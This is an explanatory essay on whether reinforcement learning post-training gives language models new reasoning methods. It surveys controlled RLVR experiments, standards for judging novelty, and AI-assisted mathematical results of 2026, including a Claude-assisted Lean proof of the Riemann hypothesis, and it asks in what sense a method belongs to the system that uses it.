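In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) summarise two earlier studies that report RLVR can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues argue that prolonged training can enable a model to solve problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues present evidence that a model can learn to combine skills it already has. But they started from a large pretrained model, so similar combinations may have appeared in its pretraining data.

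Wang and colleagues offer a simple explanation for such gains. If a problem needs five steps, and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently, it gets the whole problem right with probability

$$0.3^5 \approx 0.0024.$$

If training raises the rate for each step to 70%, the probability becomes $0.7^5 \approx 0.168$. The model has learned no new step, but it now solves about one problem in six instead of one in 400.

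The researchers tested this on four invented algebras. One imitates the three rotors of an Enigma cipher machine, with A as 0, B as 1 and so on up to Z. To combine two settings, the model adds the letters in each position and starts again from A after Z, so A, C, Z and B, B, C give B, D, B. The models trained only on single operations, and the researchers then tested them on chains of two to five. Before training, a model had failed some chains in all of 128 attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6% of these at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on the ones they solved was 60%. Accuracy on whole chains rose and fell with the product of the accuracies on the separate steps.

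The results support the explanation, but a model that fails 128 times may still be able to solve the problem. In Wang and colleagues' own example, a model with a success rate of 0.0024 has a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, and a 92% chance in 1,024. Most of their starting models had already gone through instruction tuning, so they weren't base models in the strict sense. Wang and colleagues side with those who think RLVR creates new capabilities, but the mechanism they describe makes existing steps more reliable.

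Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had previously mastered. This fits the shrinking coverage that Yue and colleagues found, since training that maximises average reward can improve results on many problems while worsening them on a few.

### An experiment with fully known pretraining data

It is hard to tell whether a trained model's procedure is new to it when nobody knows everything in its pretraining data. Abdulsalam and colleagues, at University College London, therefore trained a transformer from random weights on data they had generated themselves, consisting of strings of letters and rules for rewriting them. In one set of rules, for example, *a* can expand into *qs*, *q* into *nd* and *s* into *iq*. Each rule also works backwards, as a contraction.

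In pretraining, the model saw long random chains of single expansions and contractions. It never saw two rules applied in one step, and the chains did not lead towards any goal. In reinforcement learning, it received a string and had to reduce it to the single letter from which the researchers had produced it. One solution for *ndiq* is

$$ndiq \to qiq \to qs \to a.$$

The reward was 1 if the solution had the right format and ended in the right letter, and 0 otherwise. It did not depend on whether the steps followed the rules.

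The model had to write out every step within a limit of 256 tokens. The solution to a problem of difficulty 1 just fits if the model applies one rule at a time. At difficulty 2 it is one step too long, at difficulty 3 two steps, and so on. The problems therefore become harder because the step-by-step solution runs out of space, while the rules stay the same. Training used difficulties 1 to 3, and the test used 16 new problems at each of five difficulties. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved these shares of them:

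| Attempts | All 80 problems | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 3 | Difficulty 4 | Difficulty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.25% | 50% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 | 13.75% | 50% | 12.5% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 17.5% | 62.5% | 18.75% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |

After reinforcement learning, the model used shortcuts to solve problems in the two hardest groups within 16 attempts. A valid shortcut can combine two consecutive contractions, such as turning *qiq* directly into *a*, or do two separate contractions at once, such as turning *ndiq* into *qs*. Because the researchers knew every rule, they could check each step the model wrote and tell valid shortcuts from invalid ones.

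At first, training mainly made the model better at single contractions. Shortcuts that joined successive contractions began to spread after about 5,000 iterations and became more common than single contractions at about 12,500. Shortcuts that carried out separate contractions at once became common even later. By the end, when the model joined successive contractions, it usually used a shortcut that the researchers had seen earlier in training. The model had built up a stock of procedures that it applied to new problems.

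### Why copying successful attempts was not enough

Abdulsalam and colleagues also used the same problems and the same check to train the model by rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate only its successful attempts. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first but then levelled off, while reinforcement learning kept improving it. The gap was widest on the hardest problems.

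Rejection fine-tuning did not fail for lack of exploration, since that model tried many shortcuts too, but most of them broke the rules. The researchers explain the difference by what happens to failed attempts. Suppose $n$ out of $G$ attempts at a problem succeed, and some pattern occurs in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Leaving aside some details of the algorithm, reinforcement learning makes the pattern more common when

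$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

is positive and less common when it is negative. With two successes and two failures, an invalid shortcut that appears in one success and both failures gives 1/2 - 2/2 = -1/2, so reinforcement learning discourages it. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and copies the successful attempt as a whole, including the invalid shortcut.

This difference comes from the small number of attempts. With unlimited attempts and very small updates, both techniques would change the weights in the same direction, so reinforcement learning has no special ability to create procedures here. It selected better among the shortcuts the model tried, and the gains added up over thousands of iterations.

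### The same test in a pretrained language model

The test with letter strings could not show whether the model had learned operations or only memorised strings that earned rewards. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on circuits of logic gates. One gate, exclusive or, outputs true when exactly one of its inputs is true. So $Y \oplus Y$ is always false, and $X \oplus (Y \oplus Y)$ simplifies to $X$. The researchers replaced the names of the gates with arbitrary tokens and taught the model to remove one gate at a time, without showing it any of the shortcuts they later analysed.

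The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits that needed no shortcut, but it rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 in four groups of increasing difficulty, with 16 attempts each. Every step in these solutions was valid, and every solution used at least one shortcut.

The researchers changed the variable names for each circuit so the model could not reuse a memorised string. The model correctly applied the two shortcuts that training had required in 20 out of 20 and 22 out of 22 test circuits. It also simplified $X \lor (Y \oplus Y)$ to $X$, a closely related shortcut that training had never required, in 7 of 9 circuits. But its learning did not extend to another valid simplification, from $(X \land Y) \lor X$ to $X$, which the model used in none of the 11 circuits where it would have worked.

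In both experiments, a model acquired procedures that its starting version did not use in practice, but the starting version might have been able to solve the same problems with more space. A base model that writes out every contraction might need only a higher token limit, and the published results do not include that comparison. Even with the gate names hidden, a model that has read about logic could recognise familiar rules once it learns how the gates behave.

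Also, 32,768 failed attempts on the two hardest groups of strings do not rule out a very small success rate. But training needed only useful shortcuts to appear on easier problems, where the base model sometimes succeeded and could earn a reward, rather than complete solutions to the hardest ones. The result can therefore be consistent with the argument that RLVR never reinforces what the model never samples.

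### What pretraining has to supply

Abdulsalam and colleagues then changed the pretraining data. When contractions seldom followed one another, reinforcement learning did not reliably produce shortcuts. Shortcuts also failed to develop properly in a version where contractions were more scattered but made up as large a share of the data as in a version that had worked. The pretraining data had to include several contractions in a row before the model could learn to compress them.

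*Select and Improve* (2026) describes a similar dependence on earlier training. Its models learned separate calculations through fine-tuning, then practised problems that chained three to five of them through reinforcement learning. If the fine-tuning had included some two-part problems, reinforcement learning greatly improved the models' performance on the longer chains. Without those examples, it did not help, even though the models could do each calculation. The paper notes that this result is in tension with the finding by Yuan and colleagues that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine existing skills.

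Other experiments also give mixed results:

- In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned pairs of mathematical skills well separately but in almost all cases failed when a problem needed both. In most settings that required a new solution strategy, accuracy stayed near zero.
- In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems to 69.39%, compared with 40.27% after ordinary reinforcement learning.
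- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Trained models handled more numbers than in training and found expressions with unfamiliar structures, but remained weak when the nested calculations were on the right, as in 20 - (6 × (5 - 3)).
- *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

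Wang and colleagues' models did learn to solve chains of operations by practising single operations. A plausible reason is that they could already carry a result from one operation to the next and failed only because they made too many mistakes along the way. In the *OMEGA* problems, by contrast, the models had to work out how two different skills fit together.

Zhang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested how the effect of reinforcement learning depends on pretraining. They pretrained small models on artificial word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations and counted a solution as correct only if its steps were correct too. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. When reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose on those problems and on ones with 15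 to 20 operations.

Pretraining also had to include some examples from the same subject matter. When one setting for the word problems made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, the skills did not transfer to it. At 1%, they transferred even to problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining problems in that setting had only two operations.

This explains much of the conflict between the published results. Yue and colleagues mostly tested mathematics and programming, which appear often in pretraining data, so the base models could already solve most of what the trained models could. The studies that found new abilities used artificial tasks with more room for improvement. But the Carnegie Mellon models had only 100 million parameters, and nobody has controlled the pretraining data of a large commercial model in this way.

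### New reliability, new combinations and new steps

Researchers on both sides use the terms "new capabilities" and "new reasoning", but they often mean different things. A model gains reliability when it succeeds more often at a procedure it already completed occasionally. It gains a combination when it joins familiar steps into a procedure it had almost never carried out. It gains a step when it can perform an operation it previously could not, even in isolation.

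The evidence that reinforcement learning makes models more reliable is very strong, and neither side disputes it. Greater reliability explains the higher pass@1 in Yue and colleagues' experiments and the extra problems that a model can solve after one forced word. It also explains most of what Wang and colleagues call a new capability. The two groups could agree on every success rate and still disagree about whether a rise from 0.0024 to 0.168 counts as new.

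The disagreement is more than verbal when it concerns new combinations. Abdulsalam and colleagues give the best evidence for them, because they knew that pretraining contained no shortcuts and could check every step. This evidence is more compatible with the work of Venhoff and colleagues than it seems. If reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use each of its skills, it teaches the order and conditions that turn separate steps into a procedure. A method can consist entirely of existing steps, as column addition does.

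Reinforcement learning can therefore add methods to a model, at least in small and medium-sized models on tasks that allow new methods. On familiar mathematics, it seems mostly to make existing methods more reliable, and it sometimes makes the model lose others. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, so the term does not cover all of these effects. The string model had the parts of its shortcuts but rarely combined them.

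The case that reinforcement learning adds new steps is much weaker. Distillation seems able to add them, but then a stronger model provides the examples. The shortcuts that Qwen3-4B learned are the closest to new steps, since the model wrote as one step what it had previously written as several. It may have learned a new internal operation, or it may still carry out the old ones in sequence without writing them down. Test scores can't distinguish between these possibilities, and Abdulsalam and colleagues did not examine the network's internal activity.

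It is also unclear how far these findings apply to the strongest systems of 2026. The language models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training and repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the limits they found. To find out, someone would have to test a frontier model's base version on the same problems, with the same token limit and a very large number of attempts.

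## What makes a method new, and the record from research

The shortcuts that Qwen3-4B picked up for simplifying logic circuits were new to that model, but a logic textbook would contain all of them. We can't say whether a method is new without saying what we are comparing it with. For an AI system, four comparisons are useful:

| Standard | A method meets it if | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| New to the specification | Nobody wrote it into the code, the rewards or the instructions | Read the specification |
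| New to the training data | Nothing the system trained on sets it out | Search the data, where they are public |
| New to the system | An earlier version could not carry it out within a stated number of attempts | Test the earlier version |
| New to humanity | Nobody had found it before | Search the literature and ask specialists |

Nearly every pretrained capability meets the first standard. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on clock-face addition. It met the first three standards because it started from random weights and was trained only on pairs of numbers with their answers. But the formulas it used for adding angles are centuries old, so its method was not new to humanity.

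A method that is new to humanity is usually new to the training data too, because those data consist mostly of human writing. But a method missing from the data may still be known to people, who know many things they have never published. Outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models, so mathematicians search the literature instead. Some people have announced AI discoveries without doing this search.

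In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden similarly distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. She also described three kinds of creativity. People can combine familiar ideas, as Descartes did when he used algebra to solve problems in geometry. They can explore what a set of accepted rules allows, as when someone proves another theorem from Euclid's axioms. Or they can transform the rules, as the founders of non-Euclidean geometry did when they gave up Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. These kinds are independent of the four standards, since a modest combination can be new to humanity and a child can drop a rule that everyone else dropped long ago.

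### Two problems from combinatorics

A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of them divides another, so {4, 6, 9} is primitive and {3, 6} is not. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro proved a previously unproved statement about such sets by applying a formula that mathematicians in neighbouring fields already knew. This is combination in Boden's sense, because the formula had not been used on this problem before.

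In May, OpenAI announced that its model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. The newsletter Understanding AI describes this as the first time a language model has solved a somewhat famous problem. The problem is to find how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and four points forming two unit equilateral triangles with a common side give five. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than $n$, and the model found a counterexample. A counterexample to an open conjecture is about as clear an example as mathematics offers of something new to humanity.

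### Zeros and primes

The results that followed in August, October and November all concern the Riemann zeta function. For a number $s$ above 1, it is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots,$$

and a standard technique extends it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that, apart from a well-understood series at the negative even numbers, every zero of this function has real part 1/2. In a picture of the complex numbers, these zeros would all lie on one vertical line.

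The zeros matter because they control how regularly the primes are spread. Suppose we add up $\ln p$ once for every power of a prime $p$ (including $p$ itself) among the whole numbers up to $X$. For $X = 10$ the sum is 7.83, and in general it is close to $X$. Each zero with real part $\beta$ adds a wave to the difference between the sum and $X$, and the wave's height grows like $X^\beta$. At $X = 10^{12}$, a zero with real part 11/12 would allow errors on the scale of 100 billion. If every zero has real part 1/2, the scale is one million, which is the smallest possible because any zero with real part below 1/2 is paired with one above it.

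### Two thirds of the zeros

For decades, mathematicians have tried to show that at least a certain share of the zeros lies on the line. By the summer of 2026, the proven share had reached 41.6%. In August, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised it to 67.2%.

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and over a day and a half it coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's arguments. The new bound was a by-product of this failed attempt. Claude then downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already found the bound, and proved it again from scratch.

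The proof uses a quadratic form, an expression such as $3x^2 + 2y^2 - z^2$. This example has two positive directions and one negative direction, and those counts stay the same under any change of coordinates. The mathematician André Weil had found a way to attach such a form to the zeta function. In Claude's version, zeros on the line produce positive directions and zeros off the line produce negative ones, so counting directions gives information about the zeros.

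Linear algebra offers a way to bound such a count without knowing the form completely. Let $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ be the strengths of the directions and suppose their sum is positive. Then the number of positive directions is at least

$$\frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \dots}.$$

For strengths 3, 2 and -1, this gives 16/14, or about 1.14, so at least two directions must be positive. Claude used an inequality of this general type and could calculate the two sums from the primes without locating any zeros.

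Claude took much of the material from other people. Hugh Montgomery had introduced the main techniques in 1973, but they depended on the Riemann hypothesis. Aryan, and later Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, found ways to use them without it. Claude combined their results with Bombieri's 2000 paper. According to Anthropic, the decisive step was to treat the positive and negative directions together, without first simplifying the form. That suggests Claude also dropped a restriction that earlier work had kept, though a small one compared with Euclid's parallel postulate.

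Humans contributed little of the mathematics. The paper (Claude, 2026) attributes the argument and its verification to Claude alone and credits Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. According to Anthropic, most of his guidance was encouragement such as "keep going". Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the result and wrote a shorter version for experts.

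Other number theorists soon worked on the bound. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof by Lamzouri that the share exceeds two thirds, and an improvement to 67.35% by Knausgård. But the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that these techniques offered no path to the full hypothesis, even on a very optimistic view. Even a bound of 100% would not be enough, because it would still allow exceptions, just as the perfect squares make up 0% of the whole numbers in the long run even though there are infinitely many of them.

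Claude's bound therefore meets all four standards, as far as a literature search can establish that. Of Boden's kinds, it is mostly combination.

### The October results

In early October, OpenAI released about 700 mathematical results at once. Several concerned L-functions, which generalise the zeta function. A simple one is

$$1 - \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{5^s} - \frac{1}{7^s} + \dots,$$

which mathematicians use to compare primes that leave remainder 1 after division by 4 with primes that leave remainder 3.

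The generalised Riemann hypothesis puts the zeros of these functions on the same line. The worst possible exception would be a Landau-Siegel zero, a real zero very close to 1. If one existed, primes over a long range would mostly avoid half of the remainders they should be spread evenly across. One of OpenAI's papers argued that such zeros do not exist. Another proved a generalised quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which keeps all zeros some fixed distance away from 1 and so rules out Landau-Siegel zeros.

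OpenAI's arguments excluded real parts above 11/12 in one version and above 7/8 in another. Outside mathematicians then turned them into code that a computer can check. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) mentions an independent formalisation of the 11/12 argument, a direct formalisation for the zeta function by Alex Kontorovich, and two formalisations of refinements to the 7/8 result. Another mathematician, Murphy, used the result to prove statements about class numbers.

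Within weeks, people had found much shorter proofs that Landau-Siegel zeros do not exist. In *A sketch of the proof of non-existence of Siegel zeroes*, Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, called a version by Ben Green of Oxford particularly elegant. Green had obtained it in conversations with OpenAI's Astra model and said that "no human originality is claimed". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, reports that others used Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to simplify Green's version further. One of them, the Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto, shortened it to three pages. Bryce Kerr, who assembled another proof, asks an AI system to explain the main ideas, fills in the details himself, and asks it more questions when he gets stuck.

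Nobody doubts that the result is new to humanity. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal, who had spent decades on the problem without success, told Quanta Magazine that the proof affected him more than the quasi-Riemann result did. But Alpöge recognised the method as related to an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969, and he began to wonder how much further that argument could be taken.

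### Stepanov's argument

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website stating that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and its generalised form. He called the proof a descendant of Stepanov's.

Stepanov worked on a version of the Riemann hypothesis for clock-face arithmetic modulo a prime $q$. It concerns the number $N$ of values of $x$ for which a given polynomial $f(x)$ is a non-zero square. About half the remainders are squares, so we would expect $N$ to be about $q/2$. The hypothesis corresponds to an error in this estimate no larger than about $\sqrt q$. Weil had proved this with advanced geometry in the early 1940s, and Stepanov found an elementary proof.

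He constructed a second polynomial, not identically zero, with a root at each of the $N$ values. He also made each root count $M$ times. (In $(x-1)^3(x-4)^3$, the roots 1 and 4 each count three times, because each factor appears three times. Mathematicians say that they have multiplicity 3.) A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ roots, counted in this way. So $MN$ is at most $D$. Leaving out smaller terms, Stepanov's polynomial has degree $Mq/2 + cq$, where $c$ depends only on $f$, and dividing by $M$ gives

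$$N \le \frac{q}{2} + \frac{cq}{M}.$$

If $q$ is about 10,000 and $M = 1$, the error term is $10{,}000c$, which is too large to be useful. With $M = 100$ it is $100c$. The omitted terms grow with $M$, so the best $M$ is around $\sqrt q$, and the error is then also about $\sqrt q$.

High multiplicity is therefore essential. A root of a polynomial counts more than once if the derivative also has a root there. But there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number, which had kept mathematicians from applying Stepanov's argument to the primes themselves. Alpöge saw OpenAI's Siegel argument as Stepanov's argument without the multiplicity.

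The new proof seems to get its multiplicity from divisibility. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a Czech report on an exposition by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, describes a central idea of the proof as constructing objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. For example, a whole number that is divisible by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ and smaller than 1,000 can only be 0. For a similar reason, a polynomial with more roots than its degree must be zero.

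The conflict only arises if the divisibility is high enough, and here Alpöge and Claude used theta lifts. A theta function is a sum over squares, such as

$$1 + 2e^{-\pi t} + 2e^{-4\pi t} + 2e^{-9\pi t} + \dots,$$

with an unexpected symmetry that relates its values at $t$ and $1/t$. Functions with many symmetries of this general sort are called automorphic, and a theta lift uses a theta function to turn one automorphic function into another with a different group of symmetries. In the proof, each lift does the work of one more unit of multiplicity, so the authors chain them together. For a sum over primes up to $X$, the chain has about $\sqrt X$ lifts. With $X$ at one million, that is 1,000 lifts, one after another.

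### What Alpöge steered and what Claude supplied

Alpöge had hoped to work on this problem since his student days, and according to his note, he played a large part in the proof. He saw the connection between the Siegel argument and Stepanov. He had the two of them try to combine two quite different ideas, one of which was already new, in a simplified setting, and then led them to the corresponding real problem. He had also been looking for a determinant (a number calculated from a grid of numbers) that would work directly with automorphic functions.

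Alpöge writes that from there Claude "far outpaced" him. His main example is the length of the chain, which Claude proposed, and he says there were tens of such contributions. Claude also supplied most of the expertise in automorphic functions with larger groups of symmetries, an area in which he says he has little mastery. For these parts, he partly paraphrased a summary Claude wrote, and he warns that his paraphrase may make no sense.

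The timeline in the note covers six weeks. According to Zvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, it starts with the Stepanov determinant that OpenAI had announced on 6 October and ends with the generalised hypothesis on 16 November. On 20 October, Alpöge and Claude switched to the weighted sum over primes described above. Alpöge says he knew they would succeed once they had achieved multiplicity 2 and saw that more lifts would raise it further.

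So the proof depends on an argument by OpenAI's system, a mathematician who recognised what it resembled, and a model that could develop that resemblance into a proof. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought Alpöge had clearly been central in telling Claude which ideas to explore. In a news report reproduced in *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, on the blog Off the Kuff, he compares the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". This fits the note, but the note is the recollection of one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude, and Claude compiled the timeline.

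Claude's best-documented contribution may also look more surprising than it is. Stepanov's multiplicity was about $\sqrt q$, and $X$ in the new proof corresponds to $q$, so the natural length for the chain, by analogy, is $\sqrt X$. Alpöge himself asks what else it could have been. The hard part was taking seriously a chain whose length grows without limit as $X$ does, and then making it work.

Theta lifts were not new to Claude either. A document from Anthropic lists a "theta tower" among the routes Claude had abandoned in August, with the verdict "no escape". The entry is too short to show how closely that idea resembles the later chain. But if the two are related, Claude had the idea three months before the proof and lacked the setting in which it would work. That setting came from OpenAI's result and from Alpöge.

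### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge published the proof in Lean instead of in an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language in which every step of an argument is explicit enough for a small program, called the kernel, to check. The proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. His note mentions a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Several newspapers reported this as fact, but Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later said he had been joking about it.

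Even a proof that Lean accepts may prove a different statement from the intended one or rest on an unproved assumption. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology confirmed that the proof addresses the Riemann hypothesis as defined in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and that it relies only on the three basic axioms Lean proofs normally use. He also ran separately developed checkers, one of which accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three.

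The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the statement and the proof on 21 November, one day after the announcement. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their explanation that formal proofs show two of the checkers cannot accept an incorrect argument. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that several checkers are better than one because different people wrote them in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Rubinstein repeated the checks and found no errors.

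This is very strong evidence that the hypothesis is true, though it does not explain why the proof works. It is also evidence of historical novelty, because nobody had an accepted proof before.

### How far anyone understands the proof

Alpöge expected others to simplify the argument quickly, and they did. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a version of about 300,000 lines, meant to be readable, and another of about 76,000. The shorter one is less than half a per cent of the original length. Much of the original was therefore unnecessary, and its size is weak evidence of how deep the idea is.

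People have also begun to translate the code into ordinary mathematics. Rubinstein's exposition explains the argument in 15 steps. The 22 November version, which he wrote with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, runs to 265 pages. At that point, several intermediate results still lacked proofs a person could follow. Root.cz reports two more complete accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, both written largely with AI. As of 30 November, nobody had independently reviewed either in full.

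In December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation of the hypothesis from an estimate about a weighted sum over certain primes. Holtz reduced part of that estimate to a simpler form but did not derive the arithmetic bound it still needs. Her paper makes it easier to see what the long argument has to prove, but does not replace that argument.

Maynard was "super excited" by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying", and said that no human yet fully understood it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University was more critical, saying that mathematics is about why something is true and that the proof does not answer this at all, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. That is a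 fair judgement of 17 million lines of code, but it may not remain fair for long, since the proof became more than 200 times shorter in five days.

The mathematician Alessandro Masullo had spent almost 12 years on a different approach, working alone and without AI. He began it in the first year of his doctorate at Stanford. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford published Masullo's unfinished 940-page draft, which is meant to cover a wider family of L-functions than Alpöge's proof does. Masullo's former supervisor, Brian Conrad, considered the draft credible and without major gaps, but about eight hours later Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, notes that page 522 still contains a reminder to state and prove the main theorems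 about the zeros.

If Masullo's approach works, it would be a second proof and would show that a person could reach the result without AI. Mathematicians could then compare the two proofs. Alpöge and Claude's method would be just as new, because the two approaches have little in common.

A method should also work on more than one problem. This one already covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, the family that includes the example with remainders 1 and 3. On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced an extension to the zeta functions of certain other number systems. Its code assumes three outside theorems, and as of 30 November nobody had confirmed that its statements of them exactly match the literature.

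### Chess and machine learning

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so whatever it knows about the game is new relative to any data that people supplied. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) asked whether some of that knowledge was also new to strong human players.

The researchers looked for patterns of activity in the network that separated the line of play AlphaZero preferred from weaker ones. They kept a pattern if another network could learn it from example positions and it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's own games than of human ones. Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated these patterns. After studying AlphaZero's choices, all four did better on new positions.

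Four players are too few to say how large the effect is, and some of the gain may have come from practice. A pattern that is rare in recorded games may also be familiar to a few players. Still, the experiment tests for novelty directly, by finding out whether experts have something to learn. In Boden's terms, AlphaZero explored, finding ways to play within the existing rules of chess that people had seldom tried.

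Machine learning research has given a less favourable result. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Two cases prove little about research in general, but machine learning has no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs automatically. A system that tries hundreds of ideas on a mathematical problem can often find out which ones fail, whereas in open-ended research someone also has to judge whether a result is worth having.

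### Recombination

Many people accept that these results are correct but deny that the methods are really new, saying that language models rearrange what people have written. Each proof drew on earlier human work, which gives this view plenty of support. The primitive-sets proof used a known formula, and Claude's bound on the zeros combined the work of Aryan and others with Bombieri's. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's September proof about the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow used an approach called forcing, which the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Alpöge and Claude adapted an argument that Stepanov had made 57 years earlier.

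In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador tried to measure how widely such proofs draw on existing mathematics. He divided the subject into 35 fields and compared five proofs written in Lean, two of them found with AI. The Riemann proof covered the equivalent of 12 fields, the most of the five. When one of its steps used another, the two belonged to different fields 29% of the time, also the highest of the five. Zador compares this to how the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, by searching more moves than a person can.

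Zador's figures fit what mathematicians have said about proofs found with AI, but they are rough. He says he is not a mathematician, and he sorted the steps automatically, by the names of files and of the results inside them. The proof also contains a lot of unnecessary material, so it may draw on fields it does not need.

If he is right that the proof is a recombination on a very large scale, it has that in common with much of the best human work. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem by establishing a link between elliptic curves and modular forms. Mathematicians had long studied both subjects, and others had already conjectured the link. Tao said in March that the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas, and he counted both as reasons to value the problem.

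The objection also makes recombination sound easier than it is. If mathematics had only 10,000 known techniques, there would be about 50 million ways to choose two of them and 167 billion ways to choose three. Almost all of these would fail, as the 650 ideas that Claude tried in August did. Someone who finds a combination that works has contributed the choice and usually the adjustments that make the parts fit. Stepanov's argument and theta lifts had both been in the literature for decades, but nobody had published a way to use one in place of multiplicity in the other.

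The objection is stronger if it is about transformation. None of these systems has yet done anything that mathematicians would compare with non-Euclidean geometry. The best candidate is the chain of theta lifts. People had thought that Stepanov's argument could not apply to the whole numbers because they cannot be differentiated, and the chain removes that obstacle. In International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said that a proof people understood would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, and called it "something like a Rosetta Stone". The chain will have changed what number theorists consider possible if they can use it wherever they have lacked a derivative, but if it works only for this family of problems, it will remain an ingenious extension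 of an argument from 1969.

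## What makes a method the system's own

A method can be new without belonging to the system that carries it out. If a programmer invents a faster way to sort a list, the first computer to run her code sorts in a way nothing has sorted before, but nobody would call the method the computer's own. The word "own" can mean at least four things here:

- Origin: nobody wrote the method into the system or showed it how the method works.
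- Possession: the system holds the method in its weights and reuses it, so nobody has to supply it in the prompt.
- Choice: the system selects the method over alternatives, for reasons.
- Self-knowledge: the system can say correctly what it is doing.

An adult's method of adding in columns is usually their own in every sense except origin, because a teacher supplied it. By contrast, nobody wrote Claude's method for adding 36 and 59, and it is in Claude's weights, but Claude described a different procedure when asked.

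Part of what a system does can be its own. The small transformers that learned regression have a procedure for working out coefficients from examples, but the coefficients depend on the examples in the prompt and are not retained after it.

Choosing a method requires selecting it for a reason rather than at random. One way to test for this is to change the reasons and see whether the selection changes too. Suppose a model adds from the left when the user wants an estimate and in columns when every digit matters. If it switches whenever the request changes, it is responding to a difference that makes one method better than the other.

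When people deny that an AI system can have methods of its own, they usually mean origin.

### Lovelace's objection

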